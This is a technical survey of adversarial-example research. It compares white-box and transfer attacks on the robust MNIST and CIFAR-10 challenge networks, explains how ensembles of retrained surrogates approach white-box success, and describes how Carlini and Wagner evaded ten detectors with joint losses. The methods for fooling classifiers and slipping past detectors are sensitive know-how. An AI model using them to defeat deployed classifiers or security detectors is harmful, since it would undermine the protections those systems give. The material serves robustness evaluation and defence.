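The best attack without the weights was AdvGAN, which trains a second neural network to produce the changes to the images. How much the weights seem to help depends on which white-box attack is compared with AdvGAN. FGSM with the weights did 3.6 points worse than AdvGAN, and also did worse than three other entries that didn't have them. A single 100-step run of PGD beat AdvGAN by only 24 images out of 10,000. Repeating that run from 50 random starting points, and counting an image as a success if any of the runs fooled the classifier, beat AdvGAN by 3.1 points. The best attack of the next four years beat it by 4.8 points.

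A tester who ran only FGSM on the released network would have reported a white-box accuracy of 96.36%, although an attacker without the weights had already reduced its accuracy to 92.76%. That gap alone shows that the white-box attack was too weak.

The choice of attack method mattered just as much before the release. PGD on the public robust copy lowered the target's accuracy by only 0.7 points from its level on unaltered digits. PGD on three independently trained copies lowered it by 5.0 points, because changes that fool several copies depend less on the peculiarities of any one. Florian Tramèr submitted this second attack a week after the challenge opened, and it required no new information about the target.

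The public copy with ordinary training was also a better surrogate than the one with adversarial training, even though the second was made exactly like the target. An attacker who ignored the target's training method and used the ordinary copy would have done a point better than one who used the adversarially trained copy.

### Why one run of PGD was not enough

The structure of the MNIST network probably explains why PGD needed so many starting points. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the public and secret networks, they found that both used only 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer, and that each of these had a single weight different from zero. Such a filter looks at one pixel x at a time and computes

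max(0, αx − β),

where α and β are constants set in training. For positive α, the output is zero for every pixel darker than the threshold β/α.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a pixel of 0.1 only to 0.4, which leaves the filter's output at zero. A pixel of 0.3 could reach 0.6 and cross the threshold. But the output is flat at 0.3, so the gradient through this filter is zero and gives PGD no signal to raise the pixel. A random start changes every pixel by a random amount and moves some over the threshold, where the gradient becomes useful. More starts give PGD more chances to find a damaging combination.

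Later work fits this explanation. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the MNIST network's outputs are far from linear in the region the attacker may search. Ordinary PGD still reduced the network's accuracy to 88.21%, but only after they tuned the attack and ran 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starting points.

The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did about as well. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it moves the classifier's scores toward a wrong answer, so it needs the scores but not the weights. Croce and Hein allowed it 5,000 queries per image, and it lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.56%, while the best of the three gradient attacks they ran lowered it to 90.57%. The Square Attack's entry on the leaderboard lowered it to 88.25%.

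Releasing the weights gave attackers gradients and a private copy of the network on which they could test as many changes as they liked. On MNIST, using the private copy without gradients was enough to get within about half a point of the best result. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have protected the network very little if the organisers had put it online with its scores visible and no limit on queries.

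### CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 target was a wide residual network, which adds the input of each block of layers to that block's output. In Croce and Hein's test, it classified 87.14% of unaltered photographs correctly. They again compared their results with those of the challenge network.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Had the weights | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the public copy with ordinary training | no | July 2017 | 85.23% |
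| FGSM on the public copy with adversarial training | no | July 2017 | 67.25% |
| PGD on the public copy with adversarial training | no | July 2017 | 63.39% |
| FGSM | yes | December 2017 | 54.92% |
| PGD, 20 steps | yes | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 random starts | yes | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | yes | August 2018 | 44.71% |

Here the weights made a large difference. On the day of the release, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, 16 points lower than the best attack without the weights. Even FGSM with the weights beat every entry from the first round. The adversarially trained copy was also a far better surrogate than the ordinary one, the reverse of the MNIST result.

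But the 63.39% is the organisers' own entry. They seeded the leaderboard with standard attacks, and Mądry and colleagues reported that no outside submission did better. They counted this in favour of their defence, along with the modest MNIST results. This is weak evidence, because the leaderboard doesn't show how many people tried. All the entries used a single surrogate, and on MNIST a single robust copy had been one of the worst choices. An ensemble attack on CIFAR-10 might well have got below 63.39%, which would have made access to the weights look less useful to an attacker.

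After the release, attacks improved mostly because attackers chose a better function to maximise. Many attackers use the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. Gowal and colleagues show how this loss can send PGD in the wrong direction, using an example with one feature and two wrong classes. Raising the feature brings the first wrong class closer to the true class's score, but not past it within the budget, while lowering the feature lets the second wrong class overtake the true class. PGD raises the score of whichever wrong class is ahead at the starting point, so a single random start fails half the time, and two starts succeed 75% of the time.

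Their attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately for each wrong class and always succeeds in this example. They proved that it finds the best possible change whenever the network is linear throughout the allowed region. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear there, and MultiTargeted reduced the challenge network's accuracy to 44.03%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD with the same number of steps. On MNIST, where the network is much less linear, ordinary PGD with many starts did slightly better than MultiTargeted.

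*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 44.00% with about a fiftieth of the computation by starting PGD from points where the network's outputs differ widely. AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%. The results of three quite different methods are within 0.04 points of each other, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably not far below 44%.

The Square Attack did much worse on the CIFAR-10 network than on the MNIST one. After 5,000 queries per image, the network's accuracy was still 53.10%, 9 points higher than under AutoAttack. An attacker with the network's scores but not its weights therefore got a result about halfway between the best first-round entry and the best white-box result.

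### Attacks from other source networks

Besides the CIFAR-10 results for PGD given earlier, the original study covered the FGSM attack and the MNIST dataset. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained network per dataset with image changes computed on several source networks. The attacked networks correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered images on MNIST and 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the changes | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
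|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 95.6% | 89.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| An independently trained copy | 96.8% | 95.7% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| A different architecture | 95.4% | 96.4% | not tested | not tested |
| A copy with ordinary training | not tested | not tested | 85.6% | 86.0% |

The PGD figures for CIFAR-10 all come from seven-step attacks. For MNIST, the first two PGD figures come from attacks with 100 steps and 20 starts, and the third comes from an attack with 40 steps and one start.

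PGD with access to the weights lowered accuracy by 6.4 points more on MNIST and 14.2 points more on CIFAR-10 than PGD using an independently trained copy. With FGSM on MNIST, a transfer attack was again slightly stronger than the white-box one, leaving accuracy at 95.4% rather than 95.6%. The difference is only 20 images, but this transfer attack used a source with a different architecture. Mądry and colleagues had concentrated on same-architecture copies in their wider transfer tests because they expected those to be the most dangerous sources. That held for CIFAR-10 but not for FGSM on MNIST.

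The study provides only weak evidence that the margin loss transfers very badly. PGD on this loss, computed on an independent copy of the CIFAR-10 network, left 78.7% accuracy. In the challenge, an attack of the same kind left 64.38%, almost as low as PGD on the usual loss. The two tests used different networks and perhaps different settings, and the leaderboards do not give enough detail to determine which caused the difference.

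The wider tests also help to separate the weights from the other things an attacker might know. Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of two widths, one ten times as wide as the other, and attacked each with seven steps of PGD computed on every kind of source. These are the results for the wide network with adversarial training:

| What the surrogate shared with the target | Accuracy left |
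|---|---|
| Neither width nor adversarial training | 86.4% |
| Width only | 86.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 72.1% |
| Both | 64.2% |
| Everything, including the weights | 50.0% |

Before the weights were released, adversarially training the surrogate made the biggest difference. Matching the target's width gained the attacker only 0.4 points with ordinary training, but 7.9 points with adversarial training. How much it helps to know the architecture therefore depends on what else the attacker knows.

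### Why the gap is larger on CIFAR-10

Part of the explanation is that the best white-box attack lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 43.1 points from its level on unaltered images, but lowered the MNIST network's by only about 10.5. Hiding the MNIST network's weights could not have saved more than those 10.5 points.

As a share of the accuracy lost to the best attack with the weights, the two gaps are almost the same. The best first-round attack on MNIST lowered the network's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, which is 55% of that loss. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, also 55%. The match is partly luck, because the MNIST figure comes from a real competition and the CIFAR-10 figure from a baseline that no one improved on. The choice of scale still matters, because in percentage points the gap is four times as large on CIFAR-10.

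The gap might even be larger on MNIST if the attacks used equal effort. PGD on the single robust copy did 59% as much damage as the release-day PGD attack on CIFAR-10, but only 12% as much as a single 100-step run on MNIST. These percentages are approximate because the boards don't list the number of steps in the first-round attacks, but the difference between them is too big for the missing step counts to matter much.

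Networks without adversarial training were also more accurate when the attacker lacked their weights. For an ordinary MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD on the network itself reduced accuracy to 0.0%, while PGD on an independent copy reduced it to 26.0%. For the narrower of their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the figures were 1.2% and 6.6%, so hiding the weights would have given almost no protection.

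The way a network is trained can matter more than the dataset. An MNIST network trained on FGSM inputs had 0.0% accuracy against a PGD attack that used its weights, but 54.1% against one that used a copy trained in the same way, so all of its apparent resistance came from the attacker's not having the weights. Mądry and colleagues compared the gradients of two copies on the same image to see why copies made poorer surrogates after this kind of training. The gradients of ordinary copies pointed in somewhat similar directions. Those of FGSM-trained copies were much less similar, so a step that raised the surrogate's loss was less likely to raise the target's.

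### What two small datasets leave open

Each challenge used one secret network, but the same training recipe could have produced others. The MNIST results suggest that it matters which one was used. PGD on a single robust copy left accuracy at 97.79% in the challenge and about 96% in the study. Some of that difference of about 1.8 points may come from the attack settings, but it is more than half of the 3.1-point gap on the day the white-box leaderboard opened.

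Attackers also put very different amounts of effort into the two rounds. Those without the weights had less than four months on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, while white-box attackers could keep improving their MNIST entries until the organisers closed the challenge in May 2022. A fair comparison would give both kinds of attacker the same time and computing power. The release-day figures are closer to a fair comparison than the final ones, though the attack research from the first round was already public by then.

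Training cost may also limit how far these results generalise. Anyone can train several copies of a small MNIST network, and the organisers supplied one for free. But a faithful copy of a very large network could cost as much as the original, so an attacker who knows the full recipe might not be able to use it. Both targets were also defended in the same way, against the same kind of change, on images with only ten possible labels. We can infer little from either result about a malware detector, whose attacker has no fixed limit on how much they can change the input.

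Even for these two networks, the leaderboards give only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and a lower bound requires a proof. Croce and Hein tested another MNIST network whose developers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images are safe from any change up to 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true white-box accuracy is known to within 0.64 points. The lower bound also holds against attackers without the weights, because the proof rules out the changes they would need.

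## A hundred and two networks that differ only in their random start

Entrants in the CIFAR-10 challenge could download a network trained in much the same way as the target, but it was far less useful for finding the target's mistakes than the target's own weights. Two networks trained by the same procedure differ only in the random draws made during training, so *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) treats the target's weights as random from the attacker's point of view.

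### The target as a random draw

A near-white-box attacker has to choose a single change to the input without knowing which of the recipe's possible networks is the target, so a sensible aim is the change with the highest average loss over the distribution of those networks:

maximise E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where the average runs over the random weights θ. Nobody can compute this average for a neural network, but the attacker can sample from the distribution by running the recipe again. With m retrained copies, whose weights are θ₁ to θₘ, the attacker maximises

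(1/m) · [L(θ₁, x + δ, y) + … + L(θₘ, x + δ, y)].

This is an ensemble attack. Attacking one copy is the special case m = 1, which estimates an average from a single sample.

The change that most damages the copies may exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on how much this can weaken the attack. Suppose the copies' average loss is within G of the true average for every change within the budget. The attacker may then overrate the chosen change by up to G and underrate the best one by up to G, so the chosen change falls short of the best by at most 2G. Adding copies tends to shrink G.

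The attacker wants a wrong answer, and average loss is only a proxy for that. A change that causes an enormous loss on one network in ten can have a higher average loss than a change that narrowly fools all ten.

### How much the random start matters

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured the effect of the random draws directly. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on the same CIFAR-10 data, varying only the starting weights. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each surrogate, they made 100 different perturbations of each of 100 test images. They used the same attack settings on both surrogates, so each perturbation had a counterpart made on the other. An untargeted attack succeeded if it changed the target's prediction, and a targeted attack succeeded only if it changed that prediction to the same wrong class as the surrogate's.

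In an earlier run, with one surrogate and 100 targets of the same kind, the average perturbation fooled 36% of the targets in untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counted, and 23% in targeted ones, where the class had to match. With two surrogates, twin perturbations had the same result 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones, mostly because both twins failed. When Katzir and Elovici left out the pairs in which neither twin fooled any target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. These lower figures in turn exaggerate the disagreement, because leaving out those pairs removes many agreements but no disagreements. Still, when a perturbation from one surrogate worked, its twin usually failed.

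The target's random start seems to have mattered less. In the earlier run, the share of targets that each perturbation fooled had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45. With that mean, the standard deviation can be at most 0.48, which occurs only if every share is 0 or 1. So most perturbations must have fooled nearly all of the targets or nearly none. These figures imply that two targets picked at random would give different results for about 2 × (0.36 − 0.36² − 0.45²), or 6%, of the perturbations. Katzir and Elovici write that perfect transfer was extremely rare, which fits poorly with this calculation, so the 6% is a rough estimate.

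Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer attacks pose little threat when failure has serious consequences. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for example, would not accept a 20% chance of being caught. They argue that even an attacker with the full recipe cannot predict whether a particular input will work, but they tested this by comparing perturbations made separately on two surrogates. A near-white-box attacker can run a better test by training a few spare copies of the target and trying the finished input on them before sending it. If the targets agree as often as the figures suggest, a single spare copy would predict the result correctly about 94% of the time.

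Their attack was also weak for this purpose. They adapted HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary (the surface where its answer changes) and stops right beside it. The resulting input fools the target only if the target's boundary is nearer to the original image in that direction. If the direction is chosen without looking at either network, each is equally likely to have the nearer boundary, so about half the attempts should work. An attack that looks for directions where the surrogate's boundary is unusually close should do worse, and the 36% success rate is consistent with this.

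An attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget can push an input well past the decision boundary. Gubri and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a different architecture. Perturbations computed on a single retrained copy fooled the target 77.6% of the time at a budget of only 4/255.

Success rates were even lower on MNIST. Perturbations of 1,000 digits fooled an average of 8% of 100 retrained copies, or 2% if the copies had to predict the same wrong class as the surrogate. The same perturbations fooled random forests 74% of the time, so a network trained the same way as the surrogate is not always the easiest to fool.

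### What a surrogate's gradient is worth

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain how much of an attack's effect carries over from one network to another. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ for the surrogate's. If the step is small, the target's loss rises by approximately the product of the step's length, the length of g and the cosine of the angle between the step and g. A white-box attacker steps along g itself, where the cosine is 1. A transfer attacker steps along ĝ. With a limit of ε on the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the step, the two gains are

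white-box gain = ε‖g‖,

transfer gain = ε‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g).

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the surrogate's points along (1, 0). A step of length 0.1 along the target's gradient raises the target's loss by 0.5. A step of the same length along the surrogate's gradient raises it by 0.3, because the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.6. If the cosine were zero, the surrogate's gradient would be useless for raising the target's loss, and if the cosine were negative, a step along that gradient would lower the loss.

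If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker uses only the signs of ĝ. Each pixel then helps the attack if the surrogate has the right sign there and hurts it otherwise, in proportion to the size of the target's gradient at that pixel.

Demontis and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s and on Android malware detectors. Surrogates with higher cosines produced perturbations more like the white-box ones, and their transfer attacks came closer to the white-box error rate. The surrogates and targets were trained on separate data, so the cosines do not measure how well copies retrained on the same data agree.

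### Averaging the gradients of several copies

The cosine also explains why several copies work better than one. Take an idealised case in which every network's gradient has length 1 and any two of them, including the target's, have a cosine of c. The attacker averages the gradients of m copies. Each copy's gradient has a dot product of c with the target's, and so does their average. The squared length of the average is the sum of all m² dot products between copies, divided by m². Of these, m pair a gradient with itself and equal 1, and the other m(m − 1) equal c, so

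‖average‖² = (m + m(m − 1)c) / m² = (1 + c(m − 1)) / m.

Dividing the dot product by the length gives the cosine between the average and the target's gradient:

cosine = c√m / √(1 + c(m − 1)).

For c = 0.25, this is 0.25 with one copy, 0.38 with four and 0.46 with sixteen. As the number of copies grows, it approaches an upper limit of √c = 0.5.

The limit arises because each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all the networks share, which has length √c, and a perpendicular part unique to that network. Averaging the copies' gradients cancels their unique parts and leaves the shared one. The target's unique part comes from its own random draws, so the attacker cannot learn it by training more copies. In this idealised case, the shared direction also maximises the expected loss, so no attacker without the weights can expect a cosine above 0.5.

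In real attacks, gradients vary in length, and some pairs of networks have more closely aligned gradients than others. The formula covers one small step with a Euclidean limit, but attackers usually take many steps, and the gradients change along the way. It also predicts the rise in loss, not the success rate. An attacker with a cosine of 0.5 gets half the white-box gain, and if half is enough to change the target's predicted class, the attack succeeds. The success rate can therefore still approach 100% at a large budget, despite the cap on the cosine.

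### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Gubri and colleagues attacked one target with up to 15 independently trained networks of the same architecture. They used iterated FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, and computed the gradient at each step from one of these networks in turn. A larger ensemble therefore took more computation to train but no more to attack with. They counted only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

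| Surrogates | CIFAR-10, budget 4/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 | MNIST, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 57.8% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 74.3% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 43.1% |
| 15 | 97.8% | 98.3% | 45.2% |

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the surrogates came from the same training process as the target. The match was looser on ImageNet, which has larger photographs, because the target was a public network that someone else had trained. On CIFAR-10, using fifteen surrogates cut the attacker's failures from 22.4% to 2.2%, so knowing the target's weights could have helped very little more at this budget. Three surrogates had also worked better than one in the MNIST challenge.

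Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates with a harder goal, which was to make the target give a class chosen in advance. They found that the success rate follows

success rate = α log(m) + C,

where α and C depend on the target and the chosen class. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of points. This can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate stops at 100%.

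Liu and colleagues used public networks with many different architectures as surrogates, so the rule may not hold for retrained copies. Their theory fits retrained copies better, because it assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the same distribution as the target. They concede that this is not strictly true of their own collection. Under that assumption, the attacker's shortfall in expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of surrogates, so going from one copy to two helps far more than going from 15 to 16.

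They also found that plain averaging can break down in large ensembles. As they added networks, the gradients increasingly cancelled each other until the average was close to zero and the attack stalled. In the idealised formula, this happens when c is close to zero, because the gradients then have almost no shared part. Attacks that favour directions common to the networks' gradients avoided the problem.

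Recent work mostly tries to get more out of each surrogate. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) compares using a whole ensemble at every step with using a changing selection from it. Using three at a time from a pool of four gave the same average success as using all four, 45.2%, and cut memory use from 18.4 to 13.3 GB. An ordinary ensemble of three reached 40.6%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports 81.4% success with three surrogates against language models that accept images, and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. In the benchmark of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), ensemble attacks did consistently well against convolutional networks but gave mixed results against transformers, a newer type of architecture.

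Attackers can also choose surrogates that differ from each other. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) starts with the two object detectors whose gradients have the lowest cosine, then keeps adding the one least similar to those already chosen. This should help when the surrogates are still as similar to the target as other candidates would be. If each of m surrogate gradients has a cosine of a with the target's gradient and b with each of the others, their average has a cosine of a√m / √(1 + b(m − 1)) with the target's. For four surrogates and a = 0.25, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the result from 0.32 to 0.38. The advantage disappears if the dissimilar surrogates are also less like the target. Retrained copies give the attacker less variety to choose from, since the surrogates and target all come from one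 distribution and a and b are equal on average.

### Surrogates that beat an exact copy

An attacker with unlimited copies and a perfect optimiser could do no better than to sample surrogates from the target's own distribution. If the attacker has only one surrogate, or the attack gets stuck, a network made differently from the target can work better than a copy. In the idealised case, a typical copy's gradient has a cosine of 0.25 with the target's, while a single network whose gradient contained only the shared part would have a cosine of 0.5.

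Stopping training early seems to move a network in that direction. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved a surrogate after every epoch, or pass through the training data, and used each saved version to attack a separately trained network. The best surrogates for CIFAR-10 came from roughly epochs 20 to 40, although the network kept improving until after epoch 80. At a budget of 0.05, attacks from a fully trained ResNet18 reduced the accuracy of another ResNet18 to 15.63%. The best earlier transfer method, which also strengthens the perturbation's effect on one of the surrogate's inner layers, reduced it to 10.39%. A simpler attack from an undertrained ResNet18 reduced it to 2.23%. Miller and Vosoughi report an improvement of seven to ten percentage points over the earlier method across their targets.

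On ImageNet, an undertrained surrogate could beat a fully trained one that matched the target's architecture. Attacks made on a fully trained SENet18 reduced another SENet18's accuracy to 5.63%, while attacks made on an undertrained ResNet18 reduced it to 2.33%. Miller and Vosoughi conclude that tests which treat a same-recipe copy as the worst case, as Mądry and colleagues did, underestimate transfer attacks. Their own results limit this criticism, because undertraining gave no advantage when the surrogate and target had adversarial training that held up against iterated attacks, the kind of network Mądry and colleagues were defending.

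The cosine similarity between gradients explains only part of the effect. It rose at about the epoch where the attacks improved, but in many cases it stayed high afterwards while the attacks got worse. The loss of undertrained networks also curved less around each image, so attacks were less likely to get stuck at a point where only the surrogate's loss was high.

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) traced the timing to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Surrogates worked best just after the learning rate was cut, and changing the time of the cut changed when they peaked. At the same moment, the training loss became less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Training methods designed to find weights with this property produced surrogates up to 28.8 points more successful than early stopping did, without having to pick an epoch.

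Checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during training, can also expose a false defence. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) trained networks on FGSM inputs, then attacked each one with FGSM perturbations computed on its own checkpoints. Perturbations from early checkpoints fooled the networks more often than those from the final weights. The networks had learned to yield weak FGSM perturbations without becoming hard to fool. The paper proposes reporting a network's lowest accuracy under attacks from all its checkpoints. A near-white-box attacker has only the checkpoints of retrained copies, which may be less closely related to the target.

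Gubri and colleagues used a single training run to approximate many copies. Their method comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about the weights as a probability distribution. It repeatedly raises the learning rate, which pushes the network towards a new set of good weights, then lowers it, adds noise and saves several versions. On CIFAR-10, one run of 300 epochs produced 30 networks that together fooled the target 92.7% of the time. Matching that rate would have taken three to four independently trained copies. On ImageNet, matching the method with independent copies took about 2.5 times as much computation.

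Attacks limited by Euclidean distance succeeded only 62.1% of the time when they used fifteen exact copies of the CIFAR-10 target, against 92.4% with the Bayesian surrogates. The ordinary copies were so confident that their gradients were numerically zero for 59% of the images, compared with 3% for the Bayesian ones. The copies were faithful, but the attack could not get useful gradients from them. A tester who saw only the 62.1% would have mistaken this fault in the attack for protection from the secret weights.

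Researchers still often use saved checkpoints of a network instead of training separate networks. One method compared in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) builds an ensemble of 28 surrogates from several checkpoints of each of six or eight networks.

### If the seed leaks

This assumes that the attacker cannot reproduce the target's random draws. An attacker with a leaked seed can try to do so by repeating the training run. If the run repeats exactly, the cosine is 1 and the attacker has white-box access after a single training run. The run may not repeat exactly, for example because parallel processors add numbers in a different order and the rounding errors grow. The attacker then has another copy and would have to guess how similar it is to the target.

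A seed is also easier to guess than the weights, because programmers often choose small or familiar numbers. An attacker who narrows the seed down to ten candidates can train all ten networks and attack them together, since one of them is the target. The defender can prevent this by using a long random seed and deleting it after training. The only drawback is that the defender can't repeat the run.

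## Ten detectors tested against three attackers

A classifier's owner can add a detector, which flags adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them instead of having to classify them correctly. The attacker then needs a single change to the input that makes the classifier choose a wrong class and the detector accept it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors that seven papers had proposed over the previous year. Seven of the detectors came without code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

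### The attack and the three attackers

Most image tests fix a budget and count the errors. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead looks for the smallest change that works, and they report the average Euclidean length of these changes, called the distortion, along with the success rate. A detector can therefore help in two ways: by making the attack fail, or by forcing changes so large that people notice them. For each image, the attacker picks a wrong class t and solves

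minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ), where

ℓ(x′) = max(highest Z(x′)ᵢ over i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ; −κ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before conversion to a probability. The loss ℓ falls as the score for class t rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once class t leads by κ. A larger κ makes the network more confident in its wrong answer but requires a larger change to the input. The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the network relative to keeping the change small, and the attack searches for a good value. Against an undefended MNIST network, the average distortion was 2.05.

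Carlini and Wagner took their three attackers from the 2013 study of PDF detectors. In their tests, the unaware attacker has the classifier's weights, and the white-box attacker has the detector's as well. The third attacker knows the detector's type and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This is slightly less than a near-white-box attacker knows. When the detector is a separate model, this attacker still gets the classifier's weights, so the test measures only the benefit of hiding the detector.

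### One loss for the classifier and the detector

Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate neural network trained to distinguish natural images from adversarial ones. Its output Z_D is positive for images it classifies as adversarial and negative for those it classifies as natural. On MNIST, it detected 98% of the unaware attacker's images.

To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function G. For the N ordinary classes, G gives the classifier's own scores. It also has an extra class, "adversarial", with the score

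G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · (highest classifier score).

Suppose the classifier gives the attacker's class a score of 5 and the true class a score of 3. The classifier is already wrong. But if Z_D is 0.4, the extra class scores 1.4 × 5 = 7 and wins. If the attacker lowers Z_D to −0.4, the extra class scores 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the attacker's class wins. As long as the highest classifier score is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector would reject the image. An image that G assigns to the attacker's class therefore fools both networks.

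The attacker can now run the original attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, with an average distortion of 2.31, 13% more than without the detector. On CIFAR-10 the detector raised the distortion by less than 5%.

Grosse and colleagues had trained the classifier itself to put attacked images in the extra class. It caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images on MNIST. The white-box attack needed no joint function and succeeded every time, with a distortion of 2.26.

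### A loss that made a defence look strong

The same construction failed at first against a detector from Feinman and colleagues, who hoped that random changes to a network would disturb its answer more on an adversarial image than on a natural one. The detector uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. It runs the network repeatedly with different selections, measures how much the outputs vary, and rejects the image if this variation, U(x), exceeds a threshold τ.

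Carlini and Wagner again added an extra class, with a score of (1 + U(x) − τ) times the highest classifier score. G chose the extra class exactly when the detector would reject the image, but the detector still caught 60% of the images the attack produced.

The problem was that U depends on the network's probabilities, while the rest of the loss uses raw scores. With two classes, a probability p changes with the difference between the scores at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The detector's part of the loss can therefore become hundreds of times weaker or stronger as the image changes, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

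Their second attempt dropped U from the loss. They fixed several random dropout selections, each of which gave an ordinary network, and summed the original loss ℓ over these networks. If they all confidently classify an image as t, networks with new random selections probably will too, so the outputs will vary little. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The distortion was 3.68 on MNIST, large enough that people might begin to notice the changes, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the usual level for that dataset but still invisible.

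The attacker knew the same things in both attempts. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first, they would have reported that the detector caught most white-box attacks.

Another of Feinman and colleagues' detectors required a different approach. It rejects an image if the outputs of the network's last hidden layer are unlike those for training images of the predicted class. Carlini and Wagner first found an image that fooled the classifier, then started a second search from it with a penalty for being detected. This let them use a different c for each search. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) avoids the weighting problem altogether. At each step, its attack works on either the classifier or the detector, and moves at right angles to the other's gradient to undo as little progress as possible. The attack reduced the accuracy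 of four newer detection defences to 0% while the detectors caught none of the attacked images.

### Half the training data for each side

The third attacker needs a surrogate model trained on different data of the same kind. Carlini and Wagner split a training set in half, then trained the defender's model on one half and the attacker's on the other, using the same method for both. They ran the white-box attack on the attacker's model and tested the resulting images on the defender's.

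An undefended classifier provides the baseline. Without one, a tester couldn't tell whether a failed attack was due to the detector or to the usual difficulty of transferring changes between networks. These are the MNIST results for the detector of Grosse and colleagues:

| Attacker | Model under attack | Success rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | undefended | not given | 2.05 |
| White-box | with the detector | 100% | 2.26 |
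| Half-split surrogate | undefended | 98% | 5.1 |
| Half-split surrogate | with the detector | 98% | 5.3 |

The distortion more than doubled when the attacker lacked the weights, with or without the detector. The detector itself added only 4%. The surrogate attacker lacked the weights of the whole defended network here, because that network's classifier and detector are one model. Training on half the data may also explain some of the difference between the white-box and surrogate rows.

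The surrogate attacker did have the classifier when attacking a detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's inner layers. On MNIST, 84% of the images that only just fooled the attacker's copy of the detector also fooled the defender's copy. This rose to 98% for images that fooled the attacker's copy with higher confidence, but those images had 28% more distortion.

Images made on a surrogate with the second dropout attack fooled the target network 90% of the time on MNIST. Reaching 98% took a distortion of 4.23, only 15% more than the white-box attacker needed. Carlini and Wagner read this small gap as a success for the defence, which had made the white-box attack almost as hard as a transfer attack. The white-box attacker already had to fool a range of randomly altered networks, which is nearly the same problem as fooling a network whose weights are unknown.

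The half-split trains the defender's model on only half its usual data, so the model may be weaker than the one its owner would deploy. It also gives the attacker data that doesn't overlap with the defender's, so the test can underestimate an attacker who has the real training set. But the split needs no new data and no extra assumptions about where an attacker would find some.

### The results for all ten

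The table gives the main results for each detector. Distortions are MNIST averages unless marked CIFAR-10. A false alarm is a natural image that the detector rejects.

| Detector | How it works | Unaware attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | classifier learns an "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught | distortion 2.26 |
| Gong | separate network looks at the image | 98% caught | distortion 2.31 |
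| Metzen | separate network reads inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: distortion up 34%, to 0.227 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | looks for unusual patterns of pixel variation | caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | broken by avoiding those patterns |
| Bhagoji | classifier ignores minor patterns of variation | not tested | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
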